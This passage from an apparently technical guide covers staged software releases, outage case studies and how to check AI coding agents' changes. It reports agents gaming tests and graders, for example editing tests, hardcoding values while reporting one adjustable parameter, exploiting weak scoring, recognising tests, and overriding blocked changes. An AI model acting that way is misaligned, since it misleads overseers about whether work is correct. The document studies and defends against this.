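| 30 minutes | 6 | 36 | 16 failures | 0.05% | Under 0.01% |

Rarer faults take much longer to detect. If the new version makes an additional 0.05% of requests fail, the canary's error rate rises from 0.1% to 0.15%. By a standard calculation, it takes about 28,600 requests, or nearly two and a half hours, to have an 80% chance of detecting this rise with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

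A larger canary produces the same evidence sooner, but it also harms people faster. If the change were released to the whole system at once, the 0.5% fault would cause its first 10 failures in 12 seconds instead of ten minutes. If the team then needed ten minutes to notice and undo the release, another 500 requests would fail.

The background rate also changes during the day, so it is safer to compare the canary with unchanged instances that handle similar requests at the same time. An outage at the payment company would then raise the error rate in both groups. The unchanged instances should also have restarted recently, or the canary may look slow just because its caches are empty.

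### The Azure change that passed every stage

Azure Front Door is a Microsoft service that receives web traffic at more than 200 locations, called edge sites, and passes it on to customers' applications. On 29 October 2025, it failed worldwide for about eight hours because of a change that had gone through a staged release. In December, three managers of the service explained how this happened (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025, *Azure Front Door*).

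When a customer changes a setting, Microsoft's software translates the change into a form that the edge servers can load. A system called ConfigShield then releases it in stages, continuing only while errors and delays stay within strict limits. The health check at each stage also covers the previous stage. After a complete release, ConfigShield saves the settings as the "last known good" version, which it uses for automatic rollback.

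On 29 October, a sequence of settings changes across two versions of the translating software produced data that the edge servers couldn't process safely. Each server loaded the data, began using it for customers' requests and reported success. It then freed the memory that held the old settings, and a bug in this step crashed the server. By then, the change had passed every health check and spread worldwide, and ConfigShield had saved it as the last known good version.

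The servers were also slow to recover. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up written in March, reports that a server can recover from such a crash in about an hour if its stored copy of customers' settings is intact. A second defect made the servers discard that copy, and rebuilding hundreds of thousands of customers' settings from scratch took about four and a half hours.

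Early reports gave a different explanation. The day after the outage, The Stack (2025) quoted a Microsoft statement that a software defect had let the change "bypass safety validations", and InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* later repeated it. Microsoft's December account is probably right, because the company had had more time to investigate and identified the exact step that crashed. If so, closing a bypass would not have stopped this change, because it passed the checks.

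### When the harm comes later than the release

The Azure failure follows from a simple condition. Suppose a release has n stages with bake times t₁ to tₙ, and the harm appears a time d after a server loads the change. The first servers to receive the change are also the first to fail, at time d. If

d > t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ,

the release is over before anything goes wrong, and every stage passes.

Microsoft doesn't give the actual delay or the length of each stage, so the numbers here are invented. The release has five stages, and each server crashes 12 minutes after it loads the change.

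| Stage | Share of servers with the change | Starts, at 2 minutes a stage | Starts, at 9 minutes a stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Minute 0 | Minute 0 |
| 2 | 5% | Minute 2 | Minute 9 |
| 3 | 20% | Minute 4 | Minute 18 |
| 4 | 50% | Minute 6 | Minute 27 |
| 5 | 100% | Minute 8 | Minute 36 |
| Release complete | | Minute 10 | Minute 45 |

If each stage lasts 2 minutes, the release finishes at minute 10, so every server already has the change when the first crash comes at minute 12. If each stage lasts 9 minutes, the first crash comes during stage 2, and the release can stop while only 5% of servers have the change.

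This works only if monitoring continues on the servers that received the change earlier. In the slower release, each group of servers crashes three minutes after its own stage ends. If each check covered only the newest group, all five stages would still pass.

A longer release also delays every good change. Microsoft used to send customers' settings worldwide in 5 to 10 minutes because customers expect their edits to take effect quickly. It released new software for the same service over two to three weeks, and gave daily updates to its security data a bake time of more than 12 hours. Even a release that takes weeks may not expose a defect. The one behind Microsoft's email outage in November 2026 had been live worldwide for more than three months before the outage.

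### Microsoft's repairs

Microsoft's servers now process new settings synchronously, finishing every step, including the clean-up, before they report success. According to Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, this exposes any crash from incompatible settings within 10 seconds at every stage. Microsoft also added stages and bake time, lengthening a full release to about 45 minutes.

Another safeguard, called Food Taster, is an isolated process on each edge server that loads new settings before the rest of the server does. The server's main process loads the settings only after Food Taster has loaded them successfully, so if Food Taster crashes, the processes that serve customers never receive the bad settings. This is like having a throwaway copy on every live server, with the advantage that it has that server's own software. But Food Taster handles no customer traffic, so it could miss a fault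 that appears only when a request uses the new settings.

By March 2026, Microsoft was running Food Taster across Azure Front Door and had cut the release time to about 20 minutes, with a target of about 15 by the end of April. In a drill that January, engineers sent the system deliberately faulty settings. Food Taster crashed as intended, the update stopped within about 5 seconds, and customers' traffic was unaffected. The drill is good evidence that Food Taster can contain a crash while loading settings, the fault it was built for, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of fault.

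Microsoft has also moved some of its own critical services to a separate group of servers that runs on day-old settings. If bad settings take less than a day to cause harm, the main service should fail before those settings reach the separate group, leaving time to block them. Other teams could apply this to rollback by keeping several earlier versions and waiting at least a day before marking a new one as good.

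### Health checks that make the wrong decision

A staged release can also fail because its health check tests the wrong thing. On 30 September 2026, Microsoft was updating its ExpressRoute gateways, which connect customers' networks to Azure. The gateways have redundant instances, so one can carry traffic while another restarts. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), the health check marked restarted instances as healthy before they had recovered their settings and routes. The update then moved on to the other instance, leaving neither ready, and some customers lost their connection. After about 30 minutes, the gateways fell back on the last known good settings they had stored and reconnected.

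A day earlier, a stricter health check had prolonged a failure in Azure's AI services in Sweden. A release had emptied an internal service's caches at a busy hour, which sent about 20 times the normal traffic to a shared service behind it. The shared service ran out of network connections. Its health check required each instance to connect to the database, so Azure kept restarting instances that couldn't, although the database was working. Every restart left fewer instances to handle the load. The service began to recover only when engineers removed the database requirement from the check, more than five and a half hours after customers first had trouble.

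The two failures show why a team needs separate health checks for releases and restarts. The release check should confirm that a new instance can do its whole job, including reaching its database, before the release continues. The restart check should test only for problems that a restart could fix.

### Changes that skip the stages

On 9 October 2025, three weeks before the worldwide failure, Azure Front Door had a smaller outage because engineers bypassed ConfigShield. Two days earlier, a customer's settings change had triggered a defect in the translating software, which produced incompatible data. ConfigShield blocked the data, but some of it remained in the system. When engineers cleaned it up by hand, the bypass let the data move to the next stage, where it crashed servers.

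According to an unofficial copy of Microsoft's timeline, *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025), the clean-up started at 07:30 UTC, customers noticed problems from 07:50 and availability returned at 12:50. About 6% of requests failed in Europe and 16% in Africa, and Microsoft estimates that about 26% of its edge sites worldwide were affected. Clean-up and maintenance now go through the same stages as any other settings change. An agent can run into the same kind of blocked change, and removing the block may look like the quickest way to finish its task, so its role shouldn't include permission to override the block.

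Cloudflare had an outage on 5 December 2025 after one of two related changes wasn't released in stages. To protect customers from a newly published vulnerability in React, a widely used tool for building websites, the company needed to examine more of each web request. It began a gradual release that raised a memory limit from 128 KB to 1 MB. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the new limit, and nobody needed the tool at the time, so engineers turned it off. They made that second change through a different system, which sends settings to every server within seconds.

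According to Cloudflare (2025), the switch had worked many times before, but nobody had used it on this type of rule. The older version of Cloudflare's traffic software skipped the rule correctly, but a years-old bug made it fail when it looked for the result the rule would have produced. For about 25 minutes, requests failed for customers who accounted for about 28% of the company's web traffic.

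Unlike Azure's crash three weeks after its first outage, this fault appeared immediately, so even a brief canary should have caught it. If 28% of requests failed, a canary handling 200 requests a minute would have 56 failures in the first minute, compared with 0.2 at a background error rate of 0.1%.

After its outage on 18 November, Cloudflare had promised to stage such changes, but it hadn't finished the work when the December outage happened. Its Code Orange plan, published two weeks later, extended the staged process for software to configuration. In May 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work. A new system called Snapstone packages configuration changes, releases them gradually and rolls them back automatically if monitoring finds a problem. If a server can't read a new file, it keeps using the old one. Cloudflare says this covers its internal configuration changes "in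 most cases", so some may still go everywhere at once.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* objects that staging every configuration change takes a lot of work and makes little sense for smaller companies because it slows development. That is a fair argument against building something like Snapstone, but a team with 40 instances can still update one and wait ten minutes before updating the rest. For urgent security fixes, the team can shorten the stages instead of skipping them.

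A staged release can accidentally become a simultaneous one. Before Azure's gateway failure in September 2026, a temporary restriction had paused updates to many gateways. When the restriction expired, many updates resumed within a short period, and the restarting gateways helped overload the service that supplies their settings. A pipeline that pauses releases should therefore put the waiting changes back in a queue when the pause ends.

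### What rollback can't undo

Rollback doesn't necessarily undo what the new version has already done. On 20 February 2026, a faulty change at Cloudflare withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses from its network, which made some of those customers' services unreachable. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, report that the change was reaching customers gradually, so it had withdrawn only about a quarter of the blocks that customers had brought to Cloudflare when engineers reverted it.

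Reverting the change stopped further withdrawals but didn't restore the addresses. Some customers restored their own through Cloudflare's website. They couldn't do this for about 300 address blocks because a software bug had removed the blocks' settings from the servers, so engineers had to restore those settings by hand. The outage lasted just over six hours, and most of that time went on restoring settings.

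Deleted data also stays deleted after a rollback, so the team needs a backup that the new version can't delete, or a delay like Railway's before a deletion takes effect. Wrong data can be harder to repair than missing data because it may go unnoticed. If the canary miscalculates order totals for ten minutes, the wrong totals stay in the database after the old version returns. Recording which version wrote each order makes the wrong totals much easier to find.

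The team can't take back a message once it is sent, although an outbox like Cordon's can hold emails until the canary's bake time ends. The team can refund a payment, but the customer may already have paid a bank charge because of that payment.

Database migrations cause a different problem because all 40 instances share one database. If a migration renames the column `total` to `amount`, the 39 instances that still run the old code fail at once, even though only one instance is a canary. Returning that instance to the old version doesn't help, because the old code still can't find `total`. A safer migration makes the change in several releases:

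1. Add an empty `amount` column, which the old code ignores.
2. Release a version that reads `total` but writes to both columns, and then copy the existing values into `amount`.
3. Release a version that reads `amount` but still writes to both.
4. Release a version that uses only `amount`.
5. After weeks without problems, delete `total`.

Until the last step, the team can always go back one version without losing an order total. Deleting `total` should be a separate proposal with its own approval, and an agent shouldn't be able to combine it with the earlier steps.

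A rollback also doesn't undo the leak of a secret. If the new version writes a payment key to a log, rolling back prevents further copies, but anyone who has read the log still has the key. The team has to cancel that key and issue another. If the old version's settings contain the cancelled key, payments will fail after the rollback, so the team should store the key somewhere that a rollback doesn't change.

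A pipeline can test the rollback before the merge. In the throwaway copy, it runs the new version long enough to create orders, returns to the old version and checks that the old code can read and update them. A release should also keep the old version ready to start, because rebuilding it during an outage takes time. The rollback itself may need stages, since restarting every server at once can overload the database. When Microsoft undid the change behind the gateway failure in September 2026, it started with one region and checked the result there before continuing.

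## When the agent fits its change to the checks

Suppose the team adds a pre-merge check that caps the service's total connections at the database's limit of 1,000. The pool change would fail this check, so the team lets the agent try again. The agent tries pools of 40 and 30, which both fail, and then 25, the largest size that passes. The agent hasn't cheated, but its change leaves no connection for maintenance.

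A check is most informative when the agent making the change knows the requirement but not the particular test. If the agent can read the test, it can write a change that passes without meeting the requirement. Retrying has a similar effect even when the test is hidden, because the agent learns from each failure what won't pass. If the agent writes the test itself, the test covers only the mistakes the agent has already thought of.

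### Why retries weaken a check

Suppose a check lets through 5% of wrong changes by luck. If an agent submits 20 different wrong changes for the same task, and the results are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

A reviewer who sees only the successful attempt would think the change had passed a check that stops 95% of wrong changes. To bring the overall probability of a wrong change passing back down to 5%, the check could let through only about 0.26% of wrong changes on each try.

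Real attempts are rarely independent. If every attempt contains the same mistake and the check doesn't cover it, the first one passes. Detailed feedback can also make retries far more effective than the formula suggests. Suppose the agent is guessing the answers to a hidden test of eight yes-or-no questions. If it learns only that it failed, it needs about 128 tries on average, without repeating a guess. If the failure report lists the wrong answers, it passes by the second try.

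### Overfitting, gaming and recognising a test

An agent overfits honestly when it tries to do the task but produces a change that fits the tests better than the requirement, as with the pool of 25. It games a test when it knowingly passes without doing the task. For example, it might add a second connection pool under another name because the rule counts only the first.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several ways that coding agents fit their changes to the checks. Some agents write code that looks for the sample inputs in the visible tests, and others change the tests or their expected results. One agent working on the date library Carbon based a condition on the configuration that a visible test used. A team often can't tell from the diff whether the agent misunderstood the requirement or ignored it.

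*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures gaming by making the tests contradict the written instructions. The instructions might limit the pool to 24, while the test requires 50. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so the paper calls an agent's pass rate its "cheating rate". But an agent could also pass without meaning to cheat, if it believes the test is right and the instructions are out of date. Agents that edit harnesses can also target the tests. In one search in *CoHARL* (2026), a gate rejected all six proposed edits as attempts to restore access to hidden tests.

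An agent may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in the live system. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) quotes GPT-5.2 writing in its reasoning that "Hidden tests will check new behavior". This shows that a model can recognise a test, but not how often it does.

### How far an agent can trust its own checks

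Agents make many mistakes without intending to deceive, and their own checks miss a lot of them. Luo, Wei and colleagues measured how many in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (September 2026). They ran ten language models three times each on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, using the same simple harness, which didn't tell the models to check their work.

For each run, three language models, including one of the ten being tested, read the log and identified when the agent first had a complete solution. They also classified the agent's next round of checks as finding an error, finding none or giving no usable result. The researchers then repeated the agent's commands up to that first complete solution in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official test to see whether the solution was correct when the agent checked it.

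The agents checked their first solution in 99.5% of cases. The table gives the results for three of the models and the average of all ten.

| Model | First solution correct | Wrong solutions detected | "No error" verdicts that were right | Detected errors repaired | Final solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% | 75% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% | 71% | 78% |
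| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| Average of ten | 32% | 61% | 52% | 49% | 57% |

When an agent reported an error, it was right 93% of the time, but its "no error" verdicts were right only slightly more than half the time. At the average rates, about 319 of 1,000 first solutions are correct and 681 are wrong. The agents find no error in 288 of the correct ones and 263 of the wrong ones. Counting both missed errors and false alarms, almost 30% of the verdicts are wrong.

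The 52% figure depends heavily on how hard the tasks are. If 90% of first solutions were correct and the agents detected errors at the same rate, about 95% of "no error" verdicts would be right. But the detection rate might change. GPT-5.5 detected a smaller share of its wrong solutions than the much weaker Qwen model did, probably because a strong model's remaining mistakes are harder to see.

Luo and colleagues improved three Qwen models by training them on corrections from a stronger model, GLM-5.2. Each Qwen model worked until it had a complete solution, and then GLM-5.2 took over to check and repair it. The researchers kept only the successful runs and trained the Qwen model on GLM-5.2's part. The three models' success rates on Terminal-Bench rose from 27% to 36%, from 46% to 63% and from 38% to 50%. Training on complete runs by GLM-5.2 helped less, and on a different benchmark it cut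 the smallest model's success rate from 62% to 36%, while training on the corrections left it at 60%.

The training probably improved other skills besides checking. On average, the models' first solutions were correct 5.5 percentage points more often, and the gain from later checks and repairs grew by 7.2 points. The 7.2-point increase could come from noticing more errors or from repairing more of them, so it doesn't show that a "no error" verdict became more trustworthy.

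The measurements rely on three language models to read the logs. On 20 runs that people had also labelled, the models got all the labels right in 77% to 87% of cases. The verdicts cover only the first round of checks, and an agent may find a mistake later. Even so, a team shouldn't count an agent's report that its tests passed as a separate check.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

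A project's own tests are better evidence than tests written by an agent, but wrong changes pass them too. Most of the measurements come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in open-source Python projects. The agent receives the code and a description of the problem, and its patch must pass hidden tests based on those that came with the original human fix.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests and ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. One task involved passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used the password `secret`, which is already text, so 25 patches passed even though they didn't convert other values, such as numbers, to text.

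To find such gaps, Yu and colleagues first looked for code related to the fix that no test ran, and had a language model write tests for it. They then had a model write patches that were subtly wrong but still passed the tests, and added tests to reject them. The second step matters because a test can run a faulty line without checking the result.

Some of the 2,184 rejected patches may be acceptable, because the stronger tests are based on the official fix and can require details that nobody requested. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) rechecked a sample that included 60 rejected patches from Django, a tool for building websites, and judged eight of them correct. The true share of wrong patches is therefore probably somewhat below one in five.

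Project maintainers are stricter still. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. They didn't know which patches were AI-written. After adjusting for that acceptance rate, METR found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

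Some of that half failed to fix the problem or broke other code, but others were only badly written. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike a human contributor, couldn't revise their work after feedback.

### Tests that reject correct work

A test can also be too strict. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%), so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty. The 59.4% rate applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose from those that models often failed.

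In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name not in the description, so a correct patch with any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for something that wasn't in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that repaired three.

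OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated process with human supervision judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks to be broken, while engineers judged 249 to be broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a separate audit, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. OpenAI's engineers also found the opposite fault, judging the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks to be tests that let incomplete fixes pass.

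Overly strict tests also encourage agents to fit their changes to the tests. An agent whose correct patch fails has to guess what the test requires or recall it from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. For one, it recalled the name of a required parameter from the project's release notes. A team that adds strict tests to stop wrong changes should confirm that the tests accept several different correct solutions.

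### Grading outside the agent's reach

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system that uses agents to search for better solutions to research problems and can propose edits to its own prompts and tools. It tries to stop agents from interfering with their own grades by keeping the grading programs and any hidden data in a protected part called the kernel. Each agent works in a new sandbox that doesn't contain those files. The kernel then grades the solution in a separate sandbox and ignores the agent's account of what it ran.

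Like Exo's guardian, the kernel decides whether an edit to the harness takes effect. It rejects any edit that changes even one byte of a protected file. It then compares performance on two sets of tasks, rejects edits that raise costs by more than half, and holds edits that produce unusually large improvements for a person to review. The only self-written edit to reach this stage raised one score from 0.927 to 0.944 but doubled the cost, so the kernel rejected it.

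These barriers protect the grading program but can't correct a bad rule inside it. Agents exploited weak rules four times, usually within one round of proposals. In one task, they had to build a neural network that could add two 10-digit numbers using the fewest adjustable values. One agent wrote four of its network's five values into the program as constants and reported only one adjustable value. In another task, agents searched telescope data for planets. The grader gave credit for every isolated dip in a star's light, and one agent submitted 240 of them.

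Ganesan admits that two of the grading programs "were exploitable for a full iteration before they were fixed". In the main experiments, 39 of 104 runs improved on their starting solution, but in eight of those, some or all of the gain came from a faulty grader. Agents disclosed two of the four exploits in their notes or final messages, so reading those is an easy way to find some problems. Ganesan saw no attempt to read hidden data or escape a sandbox, but didn't search the logs systematically for one.

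In a later mode, one agent writes the grading program and another attacks it. The kernel tests the program on known cases and on the attacker's invalid solutions, and a third agent checks the final result without seeing the program. In the first run, the attacker found that the record to beat was out of date, which prevented a false claim of discovery. The attacks and the final check cost $2.09 of the run's $9.86 total.

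In the second run, all of these checks missed that the grader gave better solutions lower scores. The task was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the record was 180. The grader scored the record at 0.455 and would have scored a solution with 179 comparisons at 0.364. No agent found such a solution, so the mistake didn't change the result. Comparing the scores of two solutions, one known to be better, would have revealed it.

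### Countermeasures and their costs

**Limited retries.** Suppose an agent gets 100 tasks and can do 50 of them. Each try at those 50 has a 50% chance of being correct, and every try at the other 50 is wrong. The check passes all correct tries and 5% of wrong ones, and the agent stops at the first try that passes.

| Tries allowed | Correct changes accepted | Wrong changes accepted | Share of accepted changes that are wrong |
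|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 4 | 13% |
| 3 | 43 | 9 | 18% |
| 5 | 46 | 14 | 23% |
| 20 | 48 | 34 | 42% |

The first few retries are worthwhile because they let many more correct changes pass. Going from 5 tries to 20 lets in only one more correct change and about 21 more wrong ones. Once a task reaches the retry limit, a person has to look at it, which takes time. The pipeline should count tries per task, not per pull request, because otherwise an agent can reset the count by opening a new pull request.

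**Hidden cases.** The team can give the agent the requirement and some examples but keep other test cases secret. This gives an agent that made an honest mistake less help finding it, but the pipeline can still name the requirement that failed without revealing the input. The hidden files need to be stored where the agent can't read them. Deleting them from the project isn't enough, because Git keeps old versions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

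If someone other than the agent writes the checks, they may think of different mistakes, especially if they work from the requirement before seeing the change. But a separate tool can still write weak tests. In *AutoCodeSherpa* (2025), 140 of 245 incorrect patches passed the generated tests, and 53 of those tests checked only whether a particular error had disappeared.

An AI reviewer is cheap but misses many wrong patches. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches at three levels of effort, without seeing the grading tests. The models accepted the patch in 290 of the 495 reviews of wrong patches (59%) and rejected it in 27 of the 315 reviews of correct ones (9%). The largest model, Opus, accepted 67% of wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. Its reviews cost about 9 cents each on average, and the smallest model's cost less than half a cent. These results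 may overstate how many wrong patches the models missed, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the original request may not require what the failing test checks. At these prices an AI review is worth adding, but it can't replace a person's approval.

The pipeline can test the finished change on inputs the agent hasn't used. For example, the agent can work with Monday's recorded traffic repeatedly, while the pipeline saves Tuesday's for one final trial. In the planet search, later telescope observations that no agent could read served the same purpose. Fresh inputs also reduce the effect of retries, because a change that passed by luck on Monday's requests has to pass again on different ones. They don't help test anything missing from both days, such as a monthly billing run.

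This method uses up data. If the change fails on Tuesday's recorded traffic and the agent learns why, that recording can then be used only for practice, and the next final decision needs a new recording, such as Wednesday's.

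## Measuring how many bad changes the checks catch

Hidden cases and fresh recordings make a check harder to pass by luck, but the team still needs to know how many bad changes get through. The catch rate is the share of bad changes that the checks block, and the miss rate is the share they let through. The false alarm rate is the share of good changes that the checks block. An escaped fault is a fault that passes every pre-merge check and turns up in the live system.

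The pass rate is the easiest number to collect, but it measures none of these. Suppose two pipelines each receive the same 1,000 changes, 50 of them bad.

| Pipeline | Bad changes blocked, of 50 | Good changes blocked, of 950 | Pass rate | Bad changes let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 94% | 10 |
| B | 0 | 60 | 94% | 50 |

Pipeline B is useless, but it has the same pass rate as A. A rising pass rate is just as ambiguous, because the agent may have improved or may have learned to fit its changes to the checks.

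Counting the faults that get past the checks is necessary, but the count is always late and incomplete. For months, it would have left out the defect behind Microsoft's email outage. Calculating a catch rate also requires examining the blocked changes to find out how many were really bad.

### A trial with seeded faults

A team can measure the catch rate directly by submitting changes that it knows are bad:

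1. Collect 60 changes that caused past incidents, and rewrite each as a diff against the current version.
2. Mix them with changes known to be good, and submit them all through the agent's usual route with nothing to mark them.
3. Have one person outside the review keep the list and stop every seeded fault just before the merge.
4. Run every check on every fault, even after one check has rejected it.
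5. Count a catch only if a check objects to the fault itself, and not to something like a misplaced space.

If the checks catch 57 of the 60, the measured miss rate is 3/60, or 5%. The exact binomial method, also called Clopper–Pearson, shows how far chance could have moved this figure. The upper limit is the miss rate p at which three or fewer misses would happen only 2.5% of the time:

Σ C(60, i) pⁱ (1 − p)⁶⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summed over i = 0 to 3, so p ≈ 13.9%.

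The lower limit for the miss rate is about 1.0%, the rate at which three or more misses would happen 2.5% of the time. The true catch rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 99%. Even if the checks caught all 60 bad changes, the miss rate could still be as high as about 5%, by the 3/n rule.

The choice of faults affects the result as much as their number. In *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2016) left randomly generated errors out of their tests because software detects most of them when it starts. Real incidents are a better source of faults, but researchers disagree about how often trivial mistakes cause them. Xu and colleagues cite a Facebook study in which 42% of the configuration errors behind serious incidents were obvious, such as typing mistakes. In *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production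 Failures*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020) write that such mistakes were rare in the hundreds of incidents they had analysed. A team should therefore base its mix of faults on its own incident records. It should also alter the details of each fault, because engineers often add a check for the exact fault that caused an incident, and replaying that fault would test only the new check.

Seeded faults still make the catch rate look too high, because a team can seed only faults that it can write and submit as changes. Microsoft's email defect did harm only when several live conditions coincided, and a team can't put those conditions in a diff. If a fifth of real faults are of this kind and the checks catch none of them, a measured catch rate of 95% means a real rate of 0.8 × 95% = 76%. Some runtime faults are easy to seed, such as the one-line pool change. The team should include them even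 if it doesn't expect to catch them in its two-instance copy.

### Why catch rates don't simply multiply

Suppose an agent submits 50 bad changes to a pipeline with four checks, and each check catches half of them. If the checks are independent, the number that get through is

50 × 0.5⁴ ≈ 3.

Now suppose that ten of the 50 are invisible to all four checks. For each check to catch 25 overall, it has to catch 25 of the other 40, so it misses 37.5% of those. The number that get through is

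10 + 40 × 0.375⁴ ≈ 11.

| Number of checks | Bad changes let through, independent checks | Bad changes let through, a fifth invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 10.8 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 10.0 |

More checks of the same sort can't bring the last column below ten. Pre-merge checks share blind spots when they all run in the same small copy, or when the same language model wrote the change, its tests and the review.

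Every check should run on every fault in the seeded trial, so that the trial can show whether the checks miss the same faults. If one check misses 12 of the 60 faults and another misses 15, both would miss about 12 × 15 / 60 = 3 of the same faults if their misses were independent. If they both miss the same nine, their misses overlap heavily, and the team would gain more from adding a different kind of check than from improving either one.

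Unlike catches, false alarms accumulate with every check. Meta, Facebook's parent company, tries each configuration change on some of the live machines running the services that use it, and one failed trial blocks the change. Meta's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale* gives a hypothetical example in which a safe change has an 86% chance of passing three such trials. Adding three more lowers the chance to 23%, and leaving out the least reliable of the six raises it to 76%.

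Meta measures false alarms by repeatedly submitting a change to a configuration that no service reads. Such a change can't do any harm, so every failure is a false alarm. Meta then skips the trials that fail too often. It reports that this has cut the average failure rate of individual trials to less than a third, and that there has since been only one large problem that a skipped trial might have caught. A pipeline could test its pre-merge checks the same way, by running them on changes to an unused setting. The measured false-alarm rate would probably be too low, though, because good changes that alter behaviour on purpose can trigger alarms that an unused setting never will.

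### What research on configuration testing has found

Systems researchers were measuring catch rates for configuration checks years before AI agents were submitting changes. In 2016, Xu and colleagues tested PCheck, a tool for finding latent errors, which are bad settings that the software doesn't use until some later event, such as a backup. At one storage company, latent errors made up 48% of customers' configuration problems but 75% of the most severe ones. One such error, in the web proxy Squid, was a wrong path to a program that Squid needed only when it rotated its logs. Squid ran normally for days before hanging for more than seven hours, so a short trial in a copy would have missed the error.

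PCheck reads the software's source code, finds the instructions that will later use each setting, and runs them at start-up without side effects. It caught 15 of 21 latent errors that had caused past failures (71%) and 29 of 37 that the researchers had discovered themselves (78%). The 21 past errors are the fairer test, because the other 37 inspired the tool's design. With only 21 cases, the 95% interval for the 71% catch rate runs from 48% to 89%.

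On 830 configuration files from mailing lists and forums, PCheck reported 282 real errors and three false alarms. But about two-thirds of those errors depended on the machine, such as a path missing from the researchers' computers, and many of these settings were probably correct on the machines they came from. PCheck also can't detect a valid value that demands too much memory, or a fault that appears only under a particular workload. The pool change is an example of what *Automated Reasoning and Detection of Specious Configuration in Large Systems* (Hu, Huang and Huang, 2020) calls "specious configuration", meaning settings that are valid but perform unexpectedly badly in production.

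*Configuration Testing* (2019) proposed running a program's code with the exact values that are about to go live. An ordinary test often supplies its own settings, so a test of the web service might open a pool of five connections whatever the live configuration contains. Sun and colleagues built a version called Ctest, which runs existing tests with the proposed values instead. Some tests work only with one particular value, so the researchers try other valid values for each setting and exclude the setting from any test that fails on them. They produced 7,974 such tests from the existing tests of five cloud systems. Each edit requires running only the tests that use the settings it changes.

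Ctest caught 62 of 64 real failures caused by configuration (96.9%), using tests that already existed in the affected versions. In one, somebody had changed a setting in the database HBase from 0.1 to 2, although it had to be between 0 and 1. HBase didn't check the range, but a test failed because the software calculated the wrong number of request handlers. In another, a valid edit turned on authorisation in the data-processing system Hadoop and exposed an old bug in its code, which a check that looks only at values couldn't have found.

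The 97% isn't evidence that Ctest is better than PCheck, because the studies used different faults, and all of PCheck's were faults that start-up checks had missed. Ctest also depends heavily on the quality of the existing tests, as *Misconfiguration prevention and error cause detection for distributed-cloud applications* (2024) points out. For the pool change, Ctest would open 50 connections from one process and pass the change, unless somebody had already written a test of the total number of connections.

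Later research has tried to make such testing faster and broader. *Test-Case Prioritization for Configuration Testing* covers which tests to run first. *ECFuzz* (2024) generates configurations for large systems and runs the software with them, which can expose bugs before anyone proposes the settings that trigger them.

### Permission based on recoverability and verifier strength

When an agent edits its own prompts or tools, another language model often checks the edit, and the team needs a rule for when to trust that model's approval. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, propose letting a change go live without human approval only if the team can easily undo it and has measured the reliability of the verifier, which is any program or model that passes or fails an agent's work.

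Verifier strength, σ, is the correlation between the verifier's verdicts and those of a trusted reference. Let a be the number of good results the verifier passes, b the bad ones it fails, c the bad ones it passes and d the good ones it fails. Then

σ = (ab − cd) / √((a + c)(a + d)(b + c)(b + d)).

In one experiment, a language model judged 80 attempts at airline customer-service tasks. It passed 30 good attempts and 4 bad ones, and failed 38 bad attempts and 8 good ones, so σ = 1,108/1,580 ≈ 0.70. Perfect agreement gives a σ of 1. A verifier that passes everything scores 0, even if 95% of the work is good, which makes its verdicts 95% accurate.

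For recoverability, Wang and Qi use a number g, which is 0 if the platform has kept the old version and can simply put it back. It is 1 if the old version is gone and something has to generate a replacement, which the same verifier must then approve. The decision rule is

run without a person only if g = 0 and σ ≥ σ_min.

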